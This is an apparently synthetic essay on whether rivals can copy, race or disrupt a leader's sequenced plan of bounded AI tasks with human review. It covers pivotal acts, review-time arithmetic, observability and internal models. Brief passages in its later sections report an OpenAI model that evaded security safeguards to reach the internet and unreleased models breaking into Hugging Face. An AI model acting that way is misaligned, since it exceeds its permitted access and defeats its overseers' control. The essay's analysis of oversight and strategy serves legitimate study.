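# How rivals can respond to a long, visible sequence of bounded AI tasks

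## Bounded tasks, review between them, and what a decisive result is

Some proposals for using advanced AI safely replace one large, lasting goal with a series of bounded tasks. A bounded task has limited scope, time and resources, and it ends when the work is done. After each task, work pauses for a review step, in which people check the result and decide whether and how to go on. A sequenced plan is a series of bounded tasks that people choose in this way to reach a larger goal. Long before the plan is complete, it produces intermediate results, such as a design, a trained model, a software patch or a factory.

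The idea of dividing AI work into bounded tasks with review between them comes from work on AI safety, where it appeals because people can notice a mistake before it grows. Its early advocates also wanted such a plan to settle a contest, above all with other projects that might build a dangerous AI. A plan is decisive if completing it settles the intended contest, so that rivals can no longer undo the outcome. The leader is the project that carries out the plan, and a rival is any company or state with reason to match it, beat it or stop it. A plan with many review steps may take months or years, during which rivals can respond.

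### Task-directed AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed one version of the idea under the name "task-directed AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. The Arbital article *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can fulfil with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a "genie" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises his distinction between a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a "sovereign", which acts autonomously to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. Bostrom thought that each kind could more or less emulate the other, so they differ in how people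 control them rather than in what they could ultimately do.

Limited orders make several safety measures easier. The system can consult its user before and during the work, provided that it recognises ambiguities. Its builders can try to limit its abilities to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The builders also have less to specify. Telling a machine what it means to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but it might be simpler than fully describing everything that people value. Arbital describes the overall gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

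Specifying a task that really ends is harder than it looks. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's goal has a value of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal covers one cauldron and a limited time, and its value can't exceed 1. But a machine that maximises the goal's expected value will keep pouring, because that value equals the probability that the cauldron is full enough, which never quite reaches 1. A camera or a memory chip might be faulty, so one more bucket always raises the probability a little, say from 0.9990 to 0.9991.

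The remedy is a decision rule under which the machine accepts any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95, carries it out and then stops. But flooding the workshop would still satisfy this rule, and so would filling the cauldron and then doing some terrible damage after one o'clock. Designers would therefore need separate limits on effort and on side effects. A sequenced plan depends on the designers' success, because people can't review the finished result of a task that never ends.

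In the discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one participant outlines how the work would proceed. The AI receives a short-term objective, describes its plan and the probable consequences, waits while people check them, and then acts. People observe the results and make further requests. They do all the long-term thinking, and have to find short steps that add up to the distant goal. Another participant objects that involving people in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical.

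Checks may also miss problems. A powerful system has to summarise its plans drastically for a human reader, and *Superintelligence 15* points out that the summary helps only if the system already has some indication of which details might trouble the reader. If it is wrong about what people want and has no sign of where, its summary will not draw attention to the right details. Reviewing a completed task is easier in one respect, because people can test the result.

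The arrangement also has a political weakness. Users of a task-directed system can always order something else, so they are tempted to misuse it for as long as they have it, whereas the builders of a sovereign are tempted mainly while they are building it. Arbital treats this moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of the approach. It also matters to rivals, because a leader who has announced ten harmless tasks can still change the eleventh.

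The engineer K. Eric Drexler presented a similar picture in *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), a talk at the effective altruism conference EA Global, where he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended this to what he called comprehensive AI services, a growing range of services that includes developing new ones. Such a range could reach superhuman ability in every field without any single agent that has goals of its own.

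Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares the arrangement to how institutions run a space programme. Several AI systems propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, with AI advice. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with defined authority and budgets, and people revise the plan based on the results. This is very nearly a sequenced plan, though Drexler does not have a single leader in mind. He thinks nobody can be justifiably confident of winning a race for AI, and he favours cooperation and strong defences over victory by one project.

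### Why a limited system still had to do something large

Making a harmless AI is easy if its abilities don't matter. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples. But such a system doesn't stop other projects from building a harmful one. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which black aces are disastrous superintelligences and red aces are good ones. Any number of other cards may come first, but the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card changes the deck.

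Arbital's formal definition of a pivotal act is very broad: an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, which includes drastically enhancing human intelligence. In a contest between AI projects, the narrower sense matters. In that sense, a pivotal act is a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that removes the danger from other AI projects for good or for a very long time. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market would qualify. Arbital deliberately keeps the definition strict, because almost any useful work can look relevant if a long enough chain of indirect benefits counts.

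MIRI (2017) explained how bounded tasks fitted into this by reasoning backwards from the outcome it wanted. Humanity needs a stable period in which to make its long-term decisions without haste. The period of acute risk from AI must end first, and ending it probably requires some new technology. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any such technology, and thought that a project might then use a task-based system to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" that would be enough to end that period. The system should have only the abilities it needs for this. Arbital's *Minimality principle* gives the reason: every increment of power adds danger, so the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world. MIRI added that the project must have a large enough lead over others to spend substantial time on safety.

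It is doubtful that small, safe steps can add up to so large a result. Yudkowsky has argued that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning an act that would stop everyone else but that a system weak enough to be safe could perform. Dividing the work into tasks does not answer this argument if one of the tasks still needs a dangerously capable system. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, quotes the argument with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) but draws a different conclusion. He proposes that many companies and states bring about the change piece by piece, so that no single institution has to perform the whole act. MIRI has since moved away from its own plan. It came to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2023 it turned to seeking an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024).

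### Three strengths of "decisive"

The mildest kind of decisive result is a lasting defence. Suppose a leader uses AI to find and repair the flaws in most critical software, from operating systems to the controls of power grids. This settles the contest between attackers and defenders if attackers with later and better AI still cannot break in. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to write code with mathematical proofs that the code is correct, which a checker either accepts or rejects. He hopes for defensive systems on such a scale that attack becomes pointless.

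Critch's own example goes further. It includes a far more secure internet and a network of devices that would physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. A commenter on his essay asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether it included protection against hardware flaws. The answer matters because if the repairs only make attacks harder, better AI can erode the advantage, and the result isn't decisive.

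A stronger result is to end the danger from rival AI projects, as a pivotal act does. Yudkowsky's standard example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the processors that AI systems run on. In his reply to Critch, he said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Unlike repaired software, this result takes away rivals' ability to build the system in question, whether or not they agree.

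The strongest form of decisive result is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a more recent definition, the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. An example would be a strike that disabled all of a nuclear-armed opponent's missiles and missile submarines at once. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, and many demanding technical conditions would have to be met at once. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the leader must remove the opponent's ability or will to order a second strike, destroy the weapons for it, or protect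 its own population so well that a second strike would no longer do enough harm to deter it.

Ending the danger from rivals is close to dominating them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an actor as having a decisive advantage if it can stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development, and plausibly has the political will to do so. Such a leader would eventually dominate, even if it had only meant to make the world safe. The definition would also cover a group of countries that ran a joint AI project under a treaty with strong punishments for defectors. Whether a pivotal act leads to domination therefore depends partly on what the leader does afterwards, which rivals cannot observe in advance.

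Imitation affects these results differently. When a rival copies a software repair, the leader's program stays repaired and the rival's computers become safer. The leader loses nothing unless it had hoped to keep breaking into those computers. But a rival with equally good AI could still search for unrepaired flaws, so the defence must be nearly complete before imitation becomes harmless.

Domination depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over competitors who have only today's AI, but none over competitors who are slightly behind. Close competitors are likely if progress is gradual. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* predicts that systems built on the current approach will take months or years to become strongly superhuman, with several projects advancing at once. Some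 capabilities also work only in secret. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy who knows about them, but a hidden swarm of drones is useful to its owner only until the state discovers it.

The early Cold War shows that a large advantage can go unused and then disappear. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that the Soviet programme, with help from spies, would catch up. Several senior American officers argued for a preventive war. President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of deaths it would cause, and once Soviet bombers and missiles existed the opportunity was gone.

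Timing matters most for a pivotal act, because rivals can no longer build what the act forbids once it is complete. Before then, a rival that copies the leader's AI becomes another project the plan was supposed to stop, and may be able to attempt its own pivotal act.

### Three responses and a running example

Rivals can spoil a sequenced plan in three main ways. They can copy the intermediate results and share whatever advantage these give. They can try to reach the goal before the leader by speeding up or skipping checks. Critch warns that a project known to intend a pivotal act would frighten others into racing this way. Rivals can also disrupt the plan by sabotage or force. Patell and Guest note that governments may be tempted to do this if they fear a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is technically possible.

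In an invented example, a leader divides its plan into ten bounded tasks. Each takes three weeks of AI work followed by two weeks of review, and the next task begins only after that review ends, so the whole plan lasts 50 weeks. A rival does the same ten tasks with equally fast AI but skips the reviews, going straight from one task to the next. The example leaves open how far ahead the leader is when the rival starts.

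## Whether the lead outlasts the time spent on review

A leader that stops to review each task loses part of its lead each time. Lead here means clock-time lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current position. In the simplest case, the rival copies nothing and does all ten tasks of the running example itself, without reviewing any of them.

### The break-even lead

Let N be the number of tasks, W the weeks of AI work in each, R the weeks of review after each, and L the weeks by which the rival starts late. The leader finishes after N × (W + R) weeks and the rival after L + N × W weeks. The rival therefore finishes first if L is less than N × R. W cancels out because both sides do the same work at the same speed.

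In the example, N × R is 20 weeks. A rival that starts 13 weeks late gains two weeks on the leader with every task. It completes the seventh task in week 34, while the leader is still reviewing its seventh result, and finishes the whole plan in week 43, seven weeks before the leader. A rival that starts 26 weeks late finishes in week 56, six weeks after the leader.

The leader can lower the break-even lead by reviewing less often. If it merges the ten tasks into five six-week tasks, each still followed by two weeks of review, the break-even lead falls to 10 weeks. But a mistake can then grow for six weeks before anyone looks for it.

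Faster AI doesn't lower the break-even lead. Suppose AI work becomes ten times faster for both sides, so that each task takes 0.3 weeks, or about two days, while people still need two weeks for each review. The leader's plan now takes 23 weeks, 20 of them for review, and the break-even lead is still 20 weeks.

| AI work per task | Rival starts late by | Leader finishes | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
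| 3 weeks | 13 weeks | week 50 | week 43 |
| 3 weeks | 26 weeks | week 50 | week 56 |
| 0.3 weeks | 13 weeks | week 23 | week 16 |
| 0.3 weeks | 26 weeks | week 23 | week 29 |

The table assumes that the rival's delay stays the same when AI speeds up, which may overstate the leader's advantage. If the rival is 26 weeks behind because it still has 26 weeks of AI work to do before its first task, faster AI also cuts that delay to 2.6 weeks. The rival then finishes in the sixth week, long before the leader.

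Equal speed is also an assumption, and a leader with more computing power might work faster. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American AI company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research is hard to divide among many machines, so the American company might be only about 1.9 times as fast. At that ratio, a rival in the original example would need 57 weeks for the ten tasks, and the leader could review everything and still finish first even if both started at the same time.

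The advantage helps much less once AI work is ten times faster. The rival would then need only 5.7 weeks in total, compared with the leader's 23, so the leader would again need a head start of more than 17 weeks. To do without one, it would have to work nearly eight times as fast as the rival, up from 1.9 times. Parrack does expect computing power to convert into speed more readily as AI improves, but this would be a large increase.

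A rival that skips reviews can also lose time. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace might be no slower overall. The rival that starts 13 weeks late has seven weeks to spare, so a two-month setback would put the leader back in front. The leader can't count on such a setback, though, because the rival may be lucky enough to avoid one.

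### Whether people can keep up

In the Arbital discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought it impractical to involve people in every longer-term decision. People would need advice from AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems would in turn need people to make decisions for them. The extra human effort might then grow exponentially, rather than by the roughly hundredfold that a simple count of decisions would suggest. The same difficulty affects any plan to shorten reviews by giving the reviewers AI assistants.

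Christiano's alternative was a system that predicts what people would say if it asked them. Any task-directed system could be converted to work this way. When the original would consult a person, the converted version does so only with a small probability, and otherwise acts on its prediction of the answer. If people reviewed one task in ten on average, review in the running example would take about two weeks, so the break-even lead would also be about two weeks. Christiano argued that the converted system would fail catastrophically only if the original would have too, or if it predicted wrongly. He thought the worst errors would be easy to avoid, because predicting that people won't order something that kills them takes no subtle grasp of human values.

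Yudkowsky mostly accepted the conversion for a system whose predictions were accurate, but he doubted that the systems people ought to build would predict reliably at the most critical moments. In his example, a person can see into ten barrels and the machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the machine predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, which holds white ones. The prediction is reasonable given the machine's data but obviously wrong to the person. Yudkowsky considered such cases the reason to keep people involved.

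He also worried that small errors could accumulate. Suppose people would raise an important point in at least one of every hundred rounds of orders. A machine that predicts silence in any given round is making the guess most likely to be right, but a hundred rounds of silence could be catastrophic.

This answer addresses safety but doesn't make people faster. Prediction could replace review of routine tasks, where earlier answers are a good guide. Novel steps would still need the full two weeks of review, and a plan meant to settle a contest between AI projects is likely to have several.

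### Leads in time and leads in ideas

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might get far enough ahead to dominate even if progress were gradual. He assumed a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He believed that a great power 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, the equivalent lead would be 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a transition at 30% or more.

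The lower end of his range is about 16 weeks, less than the 20 weeks of review in the running example. A leader that started with a 16-week lead would lose all of it. If it needed a 16-week lead after review, to dominate its rivals and not merely finish before them, it would have to start with 36 weeks.

Many people had objected that no project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use all the public discoveries and its own private ones. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use the most discoveries, even though the others together discover more. It also adds to its hoard slightly faster than the second-best project, so the gap between them widens.

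In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later wrote that this argument contained a serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. In the revised toy model, a project progresses at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its clock-time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first.

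Real projects share most of their progress. If 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and 90% come from public discoveries, then in the comparison with cars, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

Suppose two projects each gain 100 ideas a year, and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks, so it is three years ahead. Public discoveries then raise the pace to 1,000 ideas a year for both, while the number of ideas only the leader has grows to 350. The leader is now further ahead in ideas, but the rival needs only 0.35 years, or about 18 weeks, to reach the leader's present position, and the ten reviews would take longer than that.

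Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century, unless the leader produced a large share of all progress. He thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably still gain a decisive advantage.

One commenter thought that the correction at most changed the time margins. Kokotajlo replied that it supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that leads tend to shrink more strongly the more widely progress is distributed. Another commenter argued that hoarding would become easier because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would be enough to offset the shrinking of leads.

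A third asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas after all. He answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky" because it assumed that the necessary clock-time lead shrinks as progress speeds up. Both measures matter for a sequenced plan. Reviews take calendar time, so the clock-time lead determines who finishes first, and the lead in ideas may determine how much the winner can then do.

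Another commenter expected later ideas in each field to be harder to find, so progress would come in bursts as projects took up new capabilities. A project might then have an overwhelming advantage in one important capability without a general lead. A plan built around that capability, such as repairing software, could then succeed even if rivals matched the project in most other respects.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

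Leading AI companies have recently had to decide how much of a lead to give up for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two kinds of delay. He had concluded that developers need to slow down enough to steer AI development safely. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

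Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's statement about the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If each six-week delay shortened a company's lead by six weeks, a company 13 weeks ahead would still lead after two delays but not after three.

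The actual setback may be far smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's model of AI progress, the delay halts only pretraining, and the company's other research and development continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Even a one-week setback would be only a sixth of the time the company spent waiting.

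Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they measure different things. Customers may get the next model six weeks later, which matters when competitors are only a few months behind. Meanwhile, the company can continue research with existing models and apply the resulting methods when training resumes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also questioned how much the delay changed, asking whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

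The other delay is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei proposed that legislation require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Unlike the postponed training run, this wait recurs with every major new model.

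Lifland reports that a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the median delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental model improvement. All the medians come from wide distributions.

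Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Gould and Bostock regard this as a weakness. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, and his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. But a small slowdown suits a leader that only wants time to check its work. Engineers who spend six weeks securing a model's weights get the full six weeks, even if research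 elsewhere in the company barely slows.

### Review alongside the next task

The leader in the running example could do something similar by starting each task while people review the one before. The AI would finish the tenth task in week 30 and the reviewers would finish in week 32. The break-even lead would fall from 20 weeks to two. If the reviewers found a fault, the leader would have to discard up to two weeks of work on the next task, but under the original plan it would have spent that time waiting.

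This works less well when AI is fast. If each task took 0.3 weeks, the AI would finish seven and begin the eighth before people had reviewed the first. A single team reviewing the results in order would not finish until the 21st week, so the leader would still need a lead of more than 17 weeks. Ten teams working at once could finish in week 5, but most of them would be checking work built on earlier results that nobody had approved yet, and an early fault could make all of that work useless.

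Parallel review also gives people less control over the plan, because they must choose each task before they know how the last one turned out. If the next task is irreversible, such as releasing software that millions of computers install, people may be unable to undo the harm from a fault they discover two weeks later.

A compromise is to let work continue but forbid anyone to use its results before the review ends. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI companies. Before using a new version of a model internally for anything except safety testing, a company would have to register it with an auditor and wait a fixed number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many AI agents work together. Training could continue during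 the wait. annawang considered blocking the training of the next version as well, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate during the wait and could all be used at once when it ended.

In a sequenced plan, the equivalent would be to let the AI design the next software patch during a review, but release the patch only after the review ended. That removes most of the delay for design or simulation tasks. It doesn't help with building a factory, where the work changes the world. It also relies on the AI being harmless while it works. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

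## What rivals can see while the plan is under way

The rival in the running example knew all ten tasks in advance. A real rival would have to infer them from what it could observe, and it would learn of each one late. The observation lag is the time between something happening inside a project and outsiders learning of it. This lag varies with the kind of work. An AI system can write software without anyone outside the building noticing, but a new factory shows up in satellite photographs.

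### One task from order to result

Suppose the leader's fourth task is to find and repair flaws in the software that controls electric power grids. Once the repairs pass review, power companies install them.

Large AI data centres are visible long before anyone gives the order to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could find such sites to enforce a treaty. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward signs.

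Rivals can learn some of the rest from permits, company documents and sales records. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located just 15% of the chips, but it looked only for large sites.

Satellite images of data centres show how much work a company could do, but very little about what it is doing. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are repairing grid software or answering customers' questions. If the leader already owns enough chips, a three-week task requires no construction, so the images may show no change while it runs.

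Job advertisements can reveal more specific information. If an AI company advertises for engineers who know grid control equipment, rivals can tell what the task is about, though perhaps not its aim. Staff can reveal more by talking. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, some of whom expected secrets to escape through leaks by insiders, job changes, espionage and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Companies also disclose information by mistake. eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* describes how documents linked to Anthropic's blog revealed its Mythos model before the company released it.

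Most of the remaining secrecy ends when the power companies receive the repair. They need to know what they are installing, and crews who replace old controllers at substations work in plain view. The leader might also publish the flaws it found, or sell its repair tool openly so that anyone can buy and test it.

Some tasks never reach this stage. If the AI improves the leader's own research tools, there may be no product, publication or construction crew for rivals to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a developer who uses AI only within its own organisation can delay the broader effects on society that would otherwise alert outsiders.

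### Existence, method and purpose

A rival may learn that a result exists, how the leader obtained it, or what larger plan it serves. It can learn these things at very different times.

News that the leader has succeeded is useful to a rival even if it reveals nothing about the method, because it shows that the goal can be reached. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that any method of repairing grid software automatically would work, and a 50% chance that its own team would find the method if there is one. The search costs $10 million and success is worth $30 million. The expected return is 10% of $30 million, or $3 million, so the rival doesn't try. Once it learns that the leader has succeeded, it knows that a method exists, and its chance of success rises to 50%. The expected return is then $15 million, which makes the search worthwhile.

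Anthropic recently tried to disclose a result while withholding the method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, summarised the findings in a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons. According to White's summary, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

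When the committee asked about these redactions, White (2026) declined to provide the missing material and accepted that its absence made METR's work hard to verify. A rival therefore knows roughly how much faster Anthropic is moving, but has to take even that partly on trust. Some results are easier to believe. Anyone can check a mathematical proof, and anyone with a copy of the repaired grid software can test whether an old attack still works.

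The larger purpose is the hardest to discover, because a bounded task usually has innocent uses. A leader might repair power grids to protect the public or to earn money. It might also repair them to protect its own country from cyberattack before doing something that would provoke one.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader is seeking lasting dominance. A leader with that aim would certainly repair the grid, and a leader without it would do so half the time. When the rival sees the repair, it should raise its estimate only to about 9.5%. A long sequence provides stronger evidence. If each task is twice as likely when the leader is seeking dominance, the estimate would rise to about 46% after four tasks and 98% after ten.

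That calculation treats every task as separate evidence, which is often wrong. If the leader has a business protecting infrastructure, that alone could innocently explain several of the tasks, and the rival would learn much less from the later ones than from the first. Even a spy who could read every document might not settle the question, because the leader can still change its later tasks.

### Missed threats and false alarms

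The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considered a similar problem between states in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers. He criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. To use this threat, each state must know roughly how close its rivals are to superintelligence.

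Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on three indicators: computing power, chips and data centres. Progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data, which satellite images can't show. He would also track talent and energy. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a better model than its developer's chips would have led observers to expect. A Chinese company released it in January 2025 after developing it with far less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their leading models. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

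The same indicators can raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The false alarm sets off sabotage, and perhaps retaliation. In his other example, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese project has adopted a powerful new architecture. The chip count looks normal, so nobody responds, and China reaches superintelligence first.

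Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret, and that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Chinese companies are hard to infiltrate, although those that release their models openly reveal a good deal. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the technology. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower.

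Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied in defence of the proposal, which Hendrycks had helped to write. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but regard this as a problem of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think states can see quite a lot, because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is so lax that a well-resourced state can obtain their information. Most projections, they say, allow months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence. Formal verification, such as checks on the location of chips, could later add to what spies learn.

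Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide. But they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, and about a million chips may be unaccounted for. Power supply might not expose the largest of these sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much.

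But finding a site doesn't reveal the algorithms that run there, so this part of the reply doesn't answer Arnold's main objection. Lax security is a better answer, since a spy inside a company can learn about methods and plans as well as chips. Lax security is also the condition most likely to change, because companies that want to protect their models from theft are trying to fix it.

Arnold's worry about speed matters less for a sequenced plan. The running example takes 50 weeks, so an intelligence agency has time to correct a first impression. His worry about indicators matters more, because the ten tasks might all run in a data centre that everybody already knows about.

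### The gap between internal and public models

Rivals can learn a great deal from a leader's products if the leader releases its best work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twelve mentioned the wish to preserve a competitive advantage, and ten mentioned that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Ten saw pressure to release models, since companies need revenue and have to impress investors.

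In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, and that it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release.

It is hard to say how far ahead Model 2 was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calculated that it led by only about a month of progress on one general index. He suspected this was too low, because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and had not given it a full range of general skills. He saw a big jump on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Anthropic itself was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer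 registered improvements. A rival that knew only the general index could easily have underestimated the model's value for research.

METR obtained a broader view than any competitor has. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement. The *Progress Report* gives no figure for the gap between these models and the public ones. METR also used unpublished information about the companies' internal operations, which shows how much access an outsider needs to study these models at all.

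In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that by November both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. That description is imprecise, and many of the sources were worried about safety and wanted the companies to slow down. But some of the evidence was already public. An unreleased version of Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem more than 150 years old, and unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

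So outsiders learned of these abilities from one notable success and one accident, and routine internal use provides neither. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into internal use, whereas a released model is open to public scrutiny.

The error can be large enough to mislead a rival about whether it can win. Suppose that a rival in the running example compares public models and concludes that it is 13 weeks behind, close enough to win by skipping all reviews. If the leader's internal work is actually 26 weeks ahead, the rival will skip its reviews and still lose.

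### The missile gap

The United States faced a similar problem in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October, so Americans knew it could build such weapons, but not how many it was building. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so even if they found no missile bases, there might be some elsewhere.

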